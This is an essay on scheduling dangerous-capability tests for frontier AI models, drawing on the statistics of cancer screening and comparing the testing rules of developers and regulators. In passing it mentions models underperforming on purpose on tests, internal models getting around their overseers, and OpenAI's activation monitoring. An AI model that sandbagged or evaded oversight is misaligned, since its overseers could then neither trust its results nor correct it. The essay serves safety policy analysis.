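Testing more often can also mean testing fewer models. British breast screening clinics faced this trade-off after the pandemic. They could invite women more often by letting them book their own appointments, but fewer women came. Duffy and colleagues estimated that inviting women every three years with 46% attendance would find 222 cancers per 10,000 women invited, not counting those found at the first screening. Inviting them every four years with 62% attendance would find 295.

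Similarly, a developer that tests every model quarterly catches 67% of dangerous capabilities. If it tests monthly but covers only the models that account for 60% of those capabilities, it catches 52%. Developers should usually test all their models before testing more often, particularly if the untested models are internal ones.

### Combining cheap and thorough tests

A developer can avoid much of the expense by running a cheap automated test often and a thorough one only when the cheap test raises an alarm. Suppose the cheap test finds 90% of dangerous capabilities but gives a false alarm on 20% of harmless models, while the thorough test finds 90% of the capabilities it checks and gives a false alarm 2% of the time.

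If the errors of the cheap and thorough tests are independent, the combination has a sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and a false alarm rate of 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%. Running it monthly catches 89% of capabilities with a six-month mean window. False alarms from the cheap test lead to about 2.4 thorough tests a year. Running the thorough test alone every quarter would take four a year and catch 75%.

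The initial test should flag models readily, because a false alarm leads only to a thorough test, while a miss may never be discovered. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may choose to give the thorough test to too many models for this reason. It adds that an unexpectedly low score can also justify further investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Developers should also run the thorough test when a model is close to the threshold, not only when its scores jump suddenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about a company policy that relies on an undefined "safety buffer", warning that a jump may be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it.

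Cancer screening programmes show how the second stage can fail. In Flanders, 9.6% of the interval cancers that followed a 2014 screening were in women whose mammogram was correctly flagged but whose follow-up examination wrongly cleared them. In the Catalan bowel programme, about 18% of cancers were in people who never completed the process, because their first test was inconclusive or they refused further examination. An AI developer could miss dangerous capabilities in the same way if its thorough test is weak, or if a product team can persuade it to skip that test.

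A bigger danger is that the cheap test can't detect some capabilities, so it never triggers the thorough test that could find them. If a fifth of capabilities are like this, the monthly combination catches 71% instead of 89%. If the developer also runs the thorough test every six months, whatever the cheap test shows, the catch rate rises to about 83%, with a total of roughly 4.4 thorough tests a year.

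## Why tests at fixed intervals mostly catch slow-moving risks

If a developer catches 67% of dangerous capabilities with quarterly tests, the ones it catches will have longer windows, on average, than the ones it misses, because of length bias. This can mislead anyone who judges a testing schedule by the capabilities found.

### Where the bias comes from

The statisticians Marvin Zelen and Manning Feinleib developed the theory in *On the theory of screening for chronic diseases* (1969). They dealt with the simplest case, a programme that examines each person only once. Hanley, Liu and Saarela (2016) reprint the paper's opening page in *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions Produced by One/Several Rounds*.

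Suppose a developer's dangerous capabilities have either slow, 12-month windows or fast, 2-month windows, and one of each kind opens every month. On any given day, 12 slow windows and 2 fast ones are open. A perfect one-off test finds all 14, of which 86% are slow. Those 14 windows last 10.6 months on average, compared with 7 months for all windows that open.

The same reasoning works for any mix of windows. The number open on the day of the test is proportional to how often windows of that length occur, multiplied by the length itself. Averaging over the open windows gives:

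mean window among cases found = E[S²] / E[S] = μ + σ²/μ

Here S is the length of a window, E means the average, μ is the true mean and σ is the standard deviation. Since σ²/μ can't be negative, the mean length among cases found is never below the true mean, and the two are equal only if every window has the same length. In the example, μ is 7 and σ is 5, so the mean among cases found is 7 + 25/7, or 10.6 months again.

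Zelen gives an equivalent formula in a chapter of *Probability, Statistics and Modelling in Public Health* (Nikulin, Commenges and Huber, 2006) and compares the effect to waiting for a bus. Someone who turns up at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one.

If window lengths are exponentially distributed, their standard deviation equals their mean, so a one-off test finds cases whose windows average twice the true mean. The bias can be larger. The Norwegian estimates for breast tumours give a mean sojourn time of 2.9 years and a standard deviation of 5.0 years, which implies that the tumours found by a single perfect round of screening would have a mean sojourn time of 11.5 years. A small number of extremely slow tumours account for most of that difference.

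Regular testing reduces the bias, because it gives fast cases more chances. With perfect tests and the same mix of 12-month and 2-month windows:

| Interval | Slow capabilities caught | Fast capabilities caught | Slow share of those found | Mean window of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 17% | 86% | 10.6 months |
| 6 months | 100% | 33% | 75% | 9.5 months |
| 3 months | 100% | 67% | 60% | 8.0 months |
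| 2 months or less | 100% | 100% | 50% | 7.0 months |

Imperfect tests make the bias worse, because a slow capability missed in one round is usually still there to be tested in the next. If the tests have a sensitivity of 70%, slow capabilities make up 80% of those found by six-monthly tests, rather than 75%. Even monthly tests then find slightly more slow capabilities than fast ones.

The first round of a new programme is the most biased because it works like a one-off test. According to *Histopathologic indicators of breast cancer biology*, screening theory predicts that length bias may almost disappear by the third round if the interval between rounds is short. The bias seemed to persist in that study's patients, perhaps because most of the cancers found after the first round came from the second, or because the interval was too long to catch the fastest-growing tumours.

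### Tumours found at screening and between screenings

If length bias matters in practice, cancers that appear between screenings (interval cancers) should grow faster than those that screening finds. Orsini, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Subtype‐Specific Tumour Growth Rate Distributions and Interval Cancer Proportions*, studied 7,818 breast cancer patients from a Swedish region that invites women for a mammogram every two years. They estimated how long each of three types of tumour takes to double in volume, and counted interval cancers among women who attended regularly.

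| Type of tumour | Mean doubling time | Share that were interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Luminal A-like | 332 days | 22% |
| Luminal B-like | 203 days | 32% |
| Triple-negative | 126 days | 49% |

Triple-negative tumours, the fastest-growing type, made up 5% of the cancers found at screening but 14% of those found between screenings. A doctor who saw only the screening results would think these tumours are much rarer than they are.

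The doubling times are less certain than the counts. Orsini and colleagues inferred them from a model that uses tumour size and whether screening found the cancer, and they warn against reading too much into individual estimates. But in *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, Nanaa, Manavaki and colleagues (2025) measured tumours directly and found a similar difference. They examined 476 interval cancers from the British programme, which screens women every three years. In 281 cases, radiologists could see the tumour when they looked back at the previous mammogram, so they could compare its size on two dates. The median doubling time was 119 days for triple-negative tumours and 272 days for luminal ones.

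Tumours found soon after a screening also grew the fastest. Those diagnosed within a year had a median doubling time of 115 days, compared with 233 days for those diagnosed in the second year and 312 days for those diagnosed later.

*Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* (Nykänen, Sudah and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups more directly, in 882 Finnish women. It looked for tumours that radiologists had overlooked on an earlier mammogram. The 99 found at a later screening had taken an average of 401 days to double, while the 28 that surfaced between screenings had taken 225. The second average is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 607 days. Studies of overlooked tumours probably also suffer from length bias, because slow tumours are more likely to appear on an old mammogram, as *Breast cancer tumor growth estimated through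 mammography screening data* points out.

Screening also misses cancers for reasons other than speed. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, and *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports British data in which 27% of interval cancers were in the densest category of breast, compared with 11% of cancers found at screening. Survival figures also suggest that interval cancers may not be especially deadly. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a Norwegian study in which women with interval cancers survived about as long as women with breast cancer who had not yet been invited to screening. If nearly all interval cancers were aggressive, their survival should have been worse.

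Slow growth can even make a tumour harder to find. Orsini and colleagues note that radiologists compare each mammogram with the previous one, and may not be suspicious if little has changed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing each new model with the last one it considered safe. If a model's ability to help with cyberattacks rises by 5% per version, no single comparison looks alarming, but after 15 versions the ability has doubled. Comparing every model with the same early baseline avoids this mistake.

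### When finding something early makes no difference

Length bias is one of three effects that can make screening look better than it is. Another is lead-time bias, which *The screening mammography paradox* (Berry, 2008) illustrates with screening that finds breast cancer three years before it would cause symptoms. Even if treatment does nothing, patients live three years longer after diagnosis because they were diagnosed three years earlier.

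The remaining effect is overdiagnosis, which Berry describes as a special case of length bias. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have killed the patient. They remain detectable without symptoms almost indefinitely, so regular screening is very likely to find them, and each one then counts as a cancer caught early and cured.

Screening for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of the nervous system, shows how misleading these effects can be. Some tumours are aggressive, but many in infants disappear without treatment. A urine test can detect both kinds. Japan began testing six-month-old babies nationally in the 1980s, and doctors found many more tumours than before.

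Two large studies in 2002 examined whether this kind of screening saved lives. *Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma*, by Woods and colleagues, reported on Quebec, which had offered the test to about 477,000 babies at three weeks and six months of age. Deaths from neuroblastoma were no lower there than in places without screening.

*Neuroblastoma Screening at One Year of Age*, by Schilling and colleagues, reported on nearly 1.5 million German children who were screened. Screening found 149 cases, and 3 of those children (2%) died. Another 55 children fell ill after a negative test, and 14 of them (25%) died. Despite this difference, the death rate in the population as a whole was about the same with screening as without it (1.3 and 1.2 per 100,000 children). The paper's estimate of overdiagnosis implies that about two thirds of the tumours found would never have needed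 treatment.

Japan decided to stop its programme in 2003. Hiyama and colleagues (2008) later found that fewer Japanese children died of neuroblastoma after screening began than before. But treatment also changed over those years, so the German and Canadian comparisons, which looked at children born at about the same time, are probably better evidence.

### Judging a schedule by its successes

An AI developer's record of early catches can mislead in much the same way. Suppose the developer with equal numbers of 12-month and 2-month windows runs perfect tests every six months. In a year, 24 windows open and it finds 16 of the capabilities, on average seven months before consequential use. That average leaves out the eight it missed, all of which had 2-month windows. If each miss counts as a lead time of zero, the average falls to 4.7 months. If safeguards take two months to build, only the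 12 capabilities with 12-month windows leave enough time.

Overdiagnosis would raise the apparent catch rate further. If the developer also produced 12 dangerous capabilities a year in research models that it would have abandoned anyway, and the tests found all of them, the rate would rise from 67% to 78%. The developer would be no better at catching the capabilities that people would have used. The extra capabilities are real, so finding them is not a false alarm, and they could still cause harm if someone stole an abandoned model's weights. But a developer should count them separately.

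Lead-time bias appears when a developer counts the time without misuse from the day it found a dangerous capability. Suppose criminals first misuse each of two models one month after its release. One developer found the capability four months before release, and the other found it on release day. The first can report five months without misuse after discovery, and the second only one. Measuring from the release date gives one month for both.

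The worst mistake would be to base the next testing schedule on the windows of the capabilities that the last schedule caught. Suppose a developer runs perfect tests once a year, and windows follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six months. The capabilities it catches have windows that average 10.1 months. To catch 79% of capabilities, it would need to test at intervals of half the true mean, or every three months. If it uses the biased average instead, it will test every five months and catch only 68%.

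The new schedule finds more of the short windows, so the next estimate is better. But the developer never quite reaches the right answer by repeating this process. It ends up testing about every 3.9 months and catching 74%.

Faster AI progress adds to the error because the recorded windows come from a period of slower progress. If progress has become 1.9 times as fast since the annual tests, the true mean window is now 3.2 months, and an estimate of 10.1 months is about three times the true mean.

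### How to correct for it

The best medical correction is to count all cases, not just those that screening found. Catalog of Bias' *Length time bias* explains that a randomised trial avoids the problem if researchers compare everyone offered screening with everyone not offered it, however their cancers were found. This comparison made the neuroblastoma results so clear. AI developers can't easily run such a trial, but retesting a random sample of their old models, including those that passed, would reveal some of the capabilities that the original tests missed.

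Developers can also estimate the average window length without using the window lengths of the capabilities they caught. They divide the number of windows open at one time (prevalence) by the number that open each month (incidence), which gives the average length in months (mean sojourn time). In the example with 12-month and 2-month windows, two windows open each month and a one-off test finds 14 capabilities. Dividing 14 by 2 gives seven months, the true mean, even though the windows of those 14 capabilities average 10.6 months.

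That calculation requires a perfect test and a count of every window that opens, including those in which nobody catches the capability. Walter and Day, in *Estimation of the Duration of a Pre-Clinical Disease State Using Screening Data*, showed how to estimate a test's sensitivity and the distribution of sojourn times together, using the cases found at a screening and those that appear between screenings. To do the same, an AI developer would need the results of its first round with a new test suite and a reasonably complete list of the capabilities that surfaced later.

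Another option is to use saved checkpoints and planned deployment dates to work out the window for each capability the tests caught, then give more weight to those the tests were less likely to catch. With perfect tests every six months, a 2-month window has a one-in-three chance of including a test, so each capability found with a 2-month window should count three times. In the example, the tests find 6 slow capabilities and 2 fast ones every six months. Counting each fast one three times gives 6 of each and an average window of seven months.

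The weighting must also account for tests sometimes missing a capability that is present, and it can't recover a kind of capability that never appears in the record. If all the very short windows closed before a test, the record contains none of them, so their weighted count is zero whatever weight is used.

Lead time is usually easier to correct. Researchers can estimate how much of a patient's survival after diagnosis is due only to the earlier diagnosis, and subtract it. *Effect of Health Care Provider Delays on Short-Term Outcomes* does this for bowel cancer patients with a formula from Duffy and colleagues:

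expected extra follow-up = (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Here t is the time since diagnosis and λ is 1 divided by the mean sojourn time. With the study's mean of 4.86 years, the correction is about 3.1 years for a patient who is alive five years after a diagnosis at screening. If the same formula held for an AI capability with a mean window of six months, early detection would account for about 5.2 of the first 12 trouble-free months after discovery, whatever the developer did.

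Some researchers estimate lead time for each patient instead. *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme* used tumour size and screening history to predict when each woman would have noticed symptoms. The median lead time was 1.23 years. If a woman had died of something else before her predicted date, the researchers marked her cancer as overdiagnosed. A developer that records its planned release date before each test can estimate lead time for each model with much less guesswork. It can also mark the models it had no plans to use.

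Correcting survival figures for length bias takes stronger assumptions. Catalog of Bias describes a method, also from Duffy and colleagues, that treats some tumours as a separate group that screening is more likely to find and that is less likely to kill. Researchers have to know or guess the size of this group and how much it differs from the rest, so they often calculate results for a range of plausible values. The correction doesn't always matter. In one study of oesophageal cancer, adjusting for lead time changed the estimated survival advantage of patients already diagnosed with a precursor condition, but also adjusting for length bias did not change it further.

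### Are there too few AI risks for this to matter?

Someone might object that length bias is a statistical effect in large populations. Breast screening programmes find thousands of tumours, while an AI developer may find only a few dangerous capabilities in a year, some of them in the same model.

The bias exists even if a developer has just one dangerous capability to catch. Perfect tests run every six months are three times as likely to catch it if its window lasts 12 months as if it lasts two.

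The bias is harder to notice when the developer has found only a few capabilities. In the example with six-monthly tests, there is a 42% chance that the first three capabilities it finds all have 12-month windows, if the finds are independent. The developer could then easily conclude that short windows don't exist.

Testing at fixed intervals is less reliable when dangerous capabilities emerge together, even though the average catch rate stays the same. Suppose three capabilities can each be caught only during a two-month window. Tests every six months miss all three about 30% of the time if the windows open independently, but 67% of the time if the capabilities belong to one model and their windows open together.

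No dataset yet demonstrates length bias in AI evaluation. Mathematically, the bias must occur when windows vary in length, some are shorter than the interval between tests, and the timing of tests is unrelated to when windows open. Its size depends on how much the windows vary, which nobody has measured. It is also unclear whether capabilities that emerge quickly are more harmful, as fast-growing tumours often are, or only harder to catch.

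To settle the question, a developer would have to record when the first capable checkpoint appeared, when each round of tests took place, when it found the capability, and when it planned to use the model. It would need the same dates for capabilities it missed. Developers that keep old checkpoints could reconstruct much of this, and the outside evaluators now working inside companies could check it. If the time between the first capable checkpoint and planned use was as long for missed capabilities as for those caught, the developer would have reason to suspect weak tests rather than infrequent ones.

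Length bias also weakens when the test date depends on the model instead of the calendar. If a developer always tests the day before release, a two-month window is as likely to contain a test as a 12-month window, but the developer has only one day to respond to the results before release.

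## Choosing what sets off a test, and what current rules require

Length bias is worst when tests follow a calendar unrelated to the models. A developer can choose a different trigger (the event that obliges it to test), such as a certain amount of added training compute, a sudden improvement on a test that takes little effort to run, a new checkpoint or a planned release. None of these catches every fast transition, and some companies' policies set no maximum time between tests.

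### What each trigger catches and misses

A calendar date is the only one of these triggers that prompts a test even if the developer hasn't changed the model. Regular retests can therefore reveal that outsiders' tools have made a released model more dangerous. But scheduled tests miss a capability whose window opens and closes between two dates, and an interval that suited last year's pace of progress may be too long for this year's.

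A compute trigger, such as testing after every fourfold gain, makes a developer test more often when progress speeds up. The gain is usually measured in effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic defines a model as having K times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with K times the training compute.

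Suppose developers test after each fourfold gain, which takes three months, windows last six months on average, and the tests have a sensitivity of 70%. If progress doubles in speed, the time between tests and the length of the windows both halve, so the catch rate stays at 67%. With quarterly tests, it would fall to 50%. But if safeguards still take two months to build, the share caught early enough drops from 48% to 35%, even with a test after each fourfold gain.

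Compute triggers work poorly when a model improves without much extra compute. In 2025 OpenAI said that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training. Effective compute should count such gains in principle, but Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A capability that appeared during brief reinforcement learning afterwards might not set off a test.

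The time between tests also grows towards the end of a training run. Suppose a run uses computing power at a constant rate for 100 days and finishes with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase would test on day 25 and day 100, leaving a 75-day gap during the part of the run when the model is most capable. Testing after every doubling would cut the longest gap to 50 days.

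A jump in an indicator that is easy to measure can trigger a thorough test at any time, so a developer that watches its indicators closely can catch very short windows. But it will miss capabilities that the indicators don't measure, and if the indicators never jump, it can go without a thorough test indefinitely.

Testing every checkpoint comes closest to continuous testing. In the invented example from earlier, a checkpoint can first carry out serious cyberattacks in week 0, employees get the model in week 6 and the public gets it in week 15. With perfect tests, a developer that tests a checkpoint every two weeks finds the capability by week 2. One that tests every 13 weeks has a 46% chance of finding it before employees get the model. One that tests only in the week before release finds it in week 14, after employees have had the model for eight weeks.

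The main problem with testing every checkpoint is the cost. Unfinished models can also look less capable than they are. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to fine-tune models partway through training before testing them, which makes the results more reliable but each round of testing slower.

If every release triggers a test, a company that releases models more often also tests more often, and each model is tested before the public gets access. But release triggers don't cover research models that the company never plans to release, like the one behind much of the attack on Hugging Face.

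| Trigger | Capability appears during a long training run | Capability appears in a short burst of later training | Outsiders' tools make a released model dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Caught if a date falls inside the window | Caught if a date falls inside the window | Found, up to one interval late |
| Fourfold compute | Caught at the next step, perhaps the end of the run | Usually missed | Missed |
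| Noticed jump | Caught if the indicators measure it | Caught if the indicators measure it | Missed unless someone keeps testing the old model |
| Every checkpoint | Caught, unless missing fine-tuning hides it | Caught | Missed |
| Every release | Caught before public use but not before internal use | Caught before public use but not before internal use | Missed |

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also relied on an alarm that doesn't need a scheduled test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are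 expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches.

Monitoring is much faster than any testing schedule, but it reacts only to what a model has done. It won't flag a model that could break into a hospital's network for anyone who asked but has never tried. An alert is therefore a good reason to test early, but a lack of alerts is a poor reason to skip a test.

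### How many months a compute step lasts

To compare a compute trigger with a calendar one, a developer has to convert it into time. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g^(t/12) in t months. Setting this equal to the size of the step, k, gives:

t = 12 × ln k / ln g

A fourfold step takes 7.2 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

Good current estimates of g are scarce, but a rough one is possible. In a footnote to the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic illustrates its baseline rate of progress with compute and efficiency each tripling in a year, which gives ninefold annual growth. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has lately progressed 1.9 times as fast as before. At 1.9 times the baseline rate, annual growth would be a factor of 9^1.9, or about 65.

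| Growth in effective compute per year | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6.0 months | 12.0 months | 15.5 months |
| 9-fold (Anthropic's illustration) | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 65-fold (1.9 times as fast as 9-fold) | 2.0 months | 4.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 81-fold (twice as fast as 9-fold) | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

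So a fourfold step probably takes about four months now. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up gives a range of 2.7 to 5.0 months. The true uncertainty is wider, because Anthropic offered the ninefold figure only as an example and METR measured benchmark scores, which may not rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute.

The same formula shows which trigger comes first when a policy has two. If a developer must test after every fourfold gain in effective compute and also every three months, the three-month deadline comes first unless compute grows more than 256-fold a year. With a six-month deadline, the compute trigger comes first once growth passes 16-fold a year. These figures are based on average growth, and a single large training run can produce a fourfold gain in a few weeks whatever the yearly rate.

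### Anthropic's rules, 2023 to 2026

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models both after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through training, and every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It said more dangerous models might need a test after every doubling of effective compute.

Anthropic also allowed a margin for error by aiming for its tests to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the level that worried the company. In the worst case, a model would narrowly avoid being flagged in one round of tests and have four times as much effective compute by the next. That would leave a factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous, which would take 2.2 months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, but about five weeks if it grew 65-fold. Anthropic would have that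 long to finish the tests, interpret them and either put safeguards in place or stop training.

Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval between assessments to six months. Under the version of its policy in force from May 2025, Anthropic began with a quick preliminary check. It then did a full assessment if the model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. It used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to measure those improvements. Anthropic aimed to reach a decision within about a month of starting the full assessment, so about seven months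 could pass between the last assessment and the next decision.

Anthropic had a looser rule for cyberattacks. It set no formal threshold for them and promised to test for them either before deployment or afterward, when it might be too late.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, changed the deadline to one for reporting. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the overall level of risk. The tests behind a report could be several months old, but the report must describe Anthropic's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Just before the next report comes out, that description can be seven months old.

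Two further rules cover models that appear between reports. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. The rule for internal models covers only the automation of research and harm from a model pursuing unintended goals, so it would not cover an employee's misuse of an internal model to make a biological weapon.

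The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff get the model, and the determination has no deadline. If it took six weeks, the analysis could appear more than ten weeks after staff began using the model. On average, the public has gotten access about nine weeks after Anthropic's staff, so the model might already be on sale by then.

The new policy is easier for outsiders to check in some ways. Anyone can see whether a report came out on time, which they could never do with private tests. Each report must also review past decisions to use the riskiest models internally, and about once a year another organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

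### Google and OpenAI

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases such as access for a few trusted testers. It fully assesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

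After each round of post-training, Google compares the new checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment. This baseline is sensible because a series of small improvements will eventually show up against it. But if someone outside Google builds a better tool for an existing model, there is no new checkpoint to compare, and Google has to rely on its monitoring of released models.

Google's framework sets alert thresholds meant to warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Its assessment rules set no fixed testing interval, but Google may test more often if progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". The quoted passage doesn't give the buffer's size.

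The buffer has to cover all the growth possible before the next assessment and while safeguards are put in place. Suppose assessments are at most six months apart and safeguards take two months. If ability doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2.2 in those eight months, so the alert threshold must be set a factor of 2.2 below the dangerous level. If ability doubles every four months, the factor is 4. At that faster pace, a model could use up the smaller buffer in 4.6 months. Allowing two months for safeguards, a company that kept that buffer would need to assess its models every 2.6 months. Google is right to want to adjust its schedule to the pace of progress, but nobody outside the company can tell when an adjustment is due.

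OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to test models before deployment and during development. In 2025 OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often than ever, so it needed tests that could keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to check that the quick tests still worked. It didn't specify how many months apart the deeper dives would be.

The case of Astra suggests that OpenAI sometimes tests early enough. The company first flagged the unreleased model on 7 August 2026. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Those 25 days are a rough guide to how long a serious test can take to reach a result.

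OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. For internal deployment, these include testing a model's alignment and monitoring its behaviour closely.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that nine of the twelve company policies published by December 2025 addressed how often to test, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The exceptions were those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI.

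### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mostly requires companies to write their own rules and follow them. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the framework must cover internal use and that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the framework.

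The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Like the deadline for Anthropic's Risk Reports, this one is for reporting, not testing. A developer that made no new assessment during the quarter would have little to summarise.

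The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to setting a testing schedule. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points they define, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with several exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

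OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian law and the European code, shows how a company can meet both sets of rules while setting few dates. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models, where the risk is that a model gets around the people overseeing it. OpenAI tests the models before deployment and may assess risks at any stage of a model's life. It treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. That is a good reason to repeat the tests, but the company doesn't commit to an interval for doing so.

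OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal frameworks separate from their voluntary safety policies, so California may not be able to enforce a promise made only in a voluntary policy.

### The longest gap under each rule

A simple way to judge a timing rule is to ask how long a company could go without testing and still comply with it.

| Rule | Trigger | Longest permitted gap | Does internal use count? |
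|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold compute, and every three months | 3 months | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold compute or six months of other improvements | 6 months, plus about a month to finish | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Reporting dates, plus significantly more capable or riskier models | 6 months between reports, with no separate limit for tests | Only for models judged to pose much greater risks of certain kinds |
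| Google, April 2026 | First external release, then a material rise in capability | No fixed limit | Partly, through checks on checkpoints |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Deployment, and unspecified points in development | No fixed limit | Partly, through tests during development |
| EU Code of Practice | Market release, plus trigger points the company defines | 6 months between report updates, with exceptions | Unclear for research models |
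| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's own framework contains | 3 months between summaries, or another reasonable schedule | Yes |

Anthropic's original rule was the strictest by this measure. A rule with no fixed limit provides no interval to put into the catch-rate formula.

A company with no limit on the gap between tests will still test far more often than Anthropic's 2023 policy required if it releases a new model every six weeks and tests each one thoroughly. But its testing schedule depends on its commercial plans. If it spends eight months on one ambitious model and uses early versions internally, the gap grows just when a large jump in capabilities is most likely.

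In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored what twelve companies promised in their policies as of late 2025, using 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

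In the part of the study most relevant to testing, on how companies analyse and evaluate risk, the median score was 17%. Even the combined best practices reached only 39%, the lowest figure for any of the four areas. This may partly be because nobody has worked out what good practice is. Although companies can copy a bank's audit committee, they have no existing method to copy for measuring how close a model is to helping with a biological weapon.

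The researchers also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which let a company decide later what it has promised. Google's statement that it may test more often if progress speeds up is a newer example. The study is limited because it scores only what companies have written down. A company with an excellent testing team would score badly if its policy were vague, and a company could score well even if it broke a precise promise every quarter.

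### Why companies moved away from fixed intervals

Anthropic doubled its testing interval from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation.

Testing less often to allow more careful tests appears to catch fewer dangerous capabilities. With a mean window of six months, even perfect tests every six months catch fewer than quarterly tests with a sensitivity of 70%. If careful tests have a more realistic sensitivity of 90%, running them every six months catches 59% of dangerous capabilities. Rushed quarterly tests catch more unless their sensitivity falls below 54%.

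But the calculation assumes that misses are random, and they may not be. Anthropic's own review found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A team in a hurry is likely to skip the same techniques each time. If rushed tests can't detect a fifth of capabilities and have a sensitivity of 70% for the rest, quarterly testing catches only 54%, which is less than the slower schedule catches. Anthropic could also have kept the three-month deadline for quick tests and allowed six months for thorough ones, which would have dealt with most of the problem.

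The reasons for version 3 are more fundamental. In February 2026 Anthropic said that confidently ruling out one of its research-automation thresholds was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If a test can no longer show that a model is safe, running it on schedule achieves little, whereas a report can include other evidence. Anthropic also argues that a company that paused alone to meet its own rules might let less careful developers take the lead. That argument concerns how to respond when a test finds a dangerous capability, and it doesn't obviously count against testing on a fixed date.

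GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is cautiously favourable. It welcomes the greater transparency and considers it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. It also notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to tell people, and raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

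Fines for breaking one's own framework may also discourage companies from committing to specific test dates. A company that promises a test every 90 days and finishes on day 93 has clearly broken its promise, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to test "as appropriate." Lawmakers who want dates in the frameworks will probably have to require them.

### Using several triggers at once

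A developer can set several triggers and test whenever the first one is met. Quick tests on every checkpoint would cover sudden gains in capability during training, and a thorough test before employees get the model would cover internal use. A calendar deadline would limit the time between tests for everything else, including models already released and research models that nobody plans to release.

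When the danger begins at public release, testing before each release as well as on a fixed schedule catches many more dangerous capabilities. A developer that catches 67% of them with quarterly tests would catch 90% by adding an independent test with 70% sensitivity just before each release. However, the additional capabilities are all found at that point, so finding them helps only if the company is willing to delay the release.

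Instead of fixing the calendar part of such a rule at a set number of months, a regulator could require tests at intervals of three quarters of the latest measured doubling time. That would have meant testing every five and a quarter months when ability doubled every seven months, and would mean every three months with a doubling time of four. The catch rate stays at about two thirds as long as the windows shrink in proportion. Companies would have an incentive to argue for a long doubling time, so somebody else should measure it, perhaps the outside evaluators who now work inside some of the companies.

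## Lengthening the window by making developers wait

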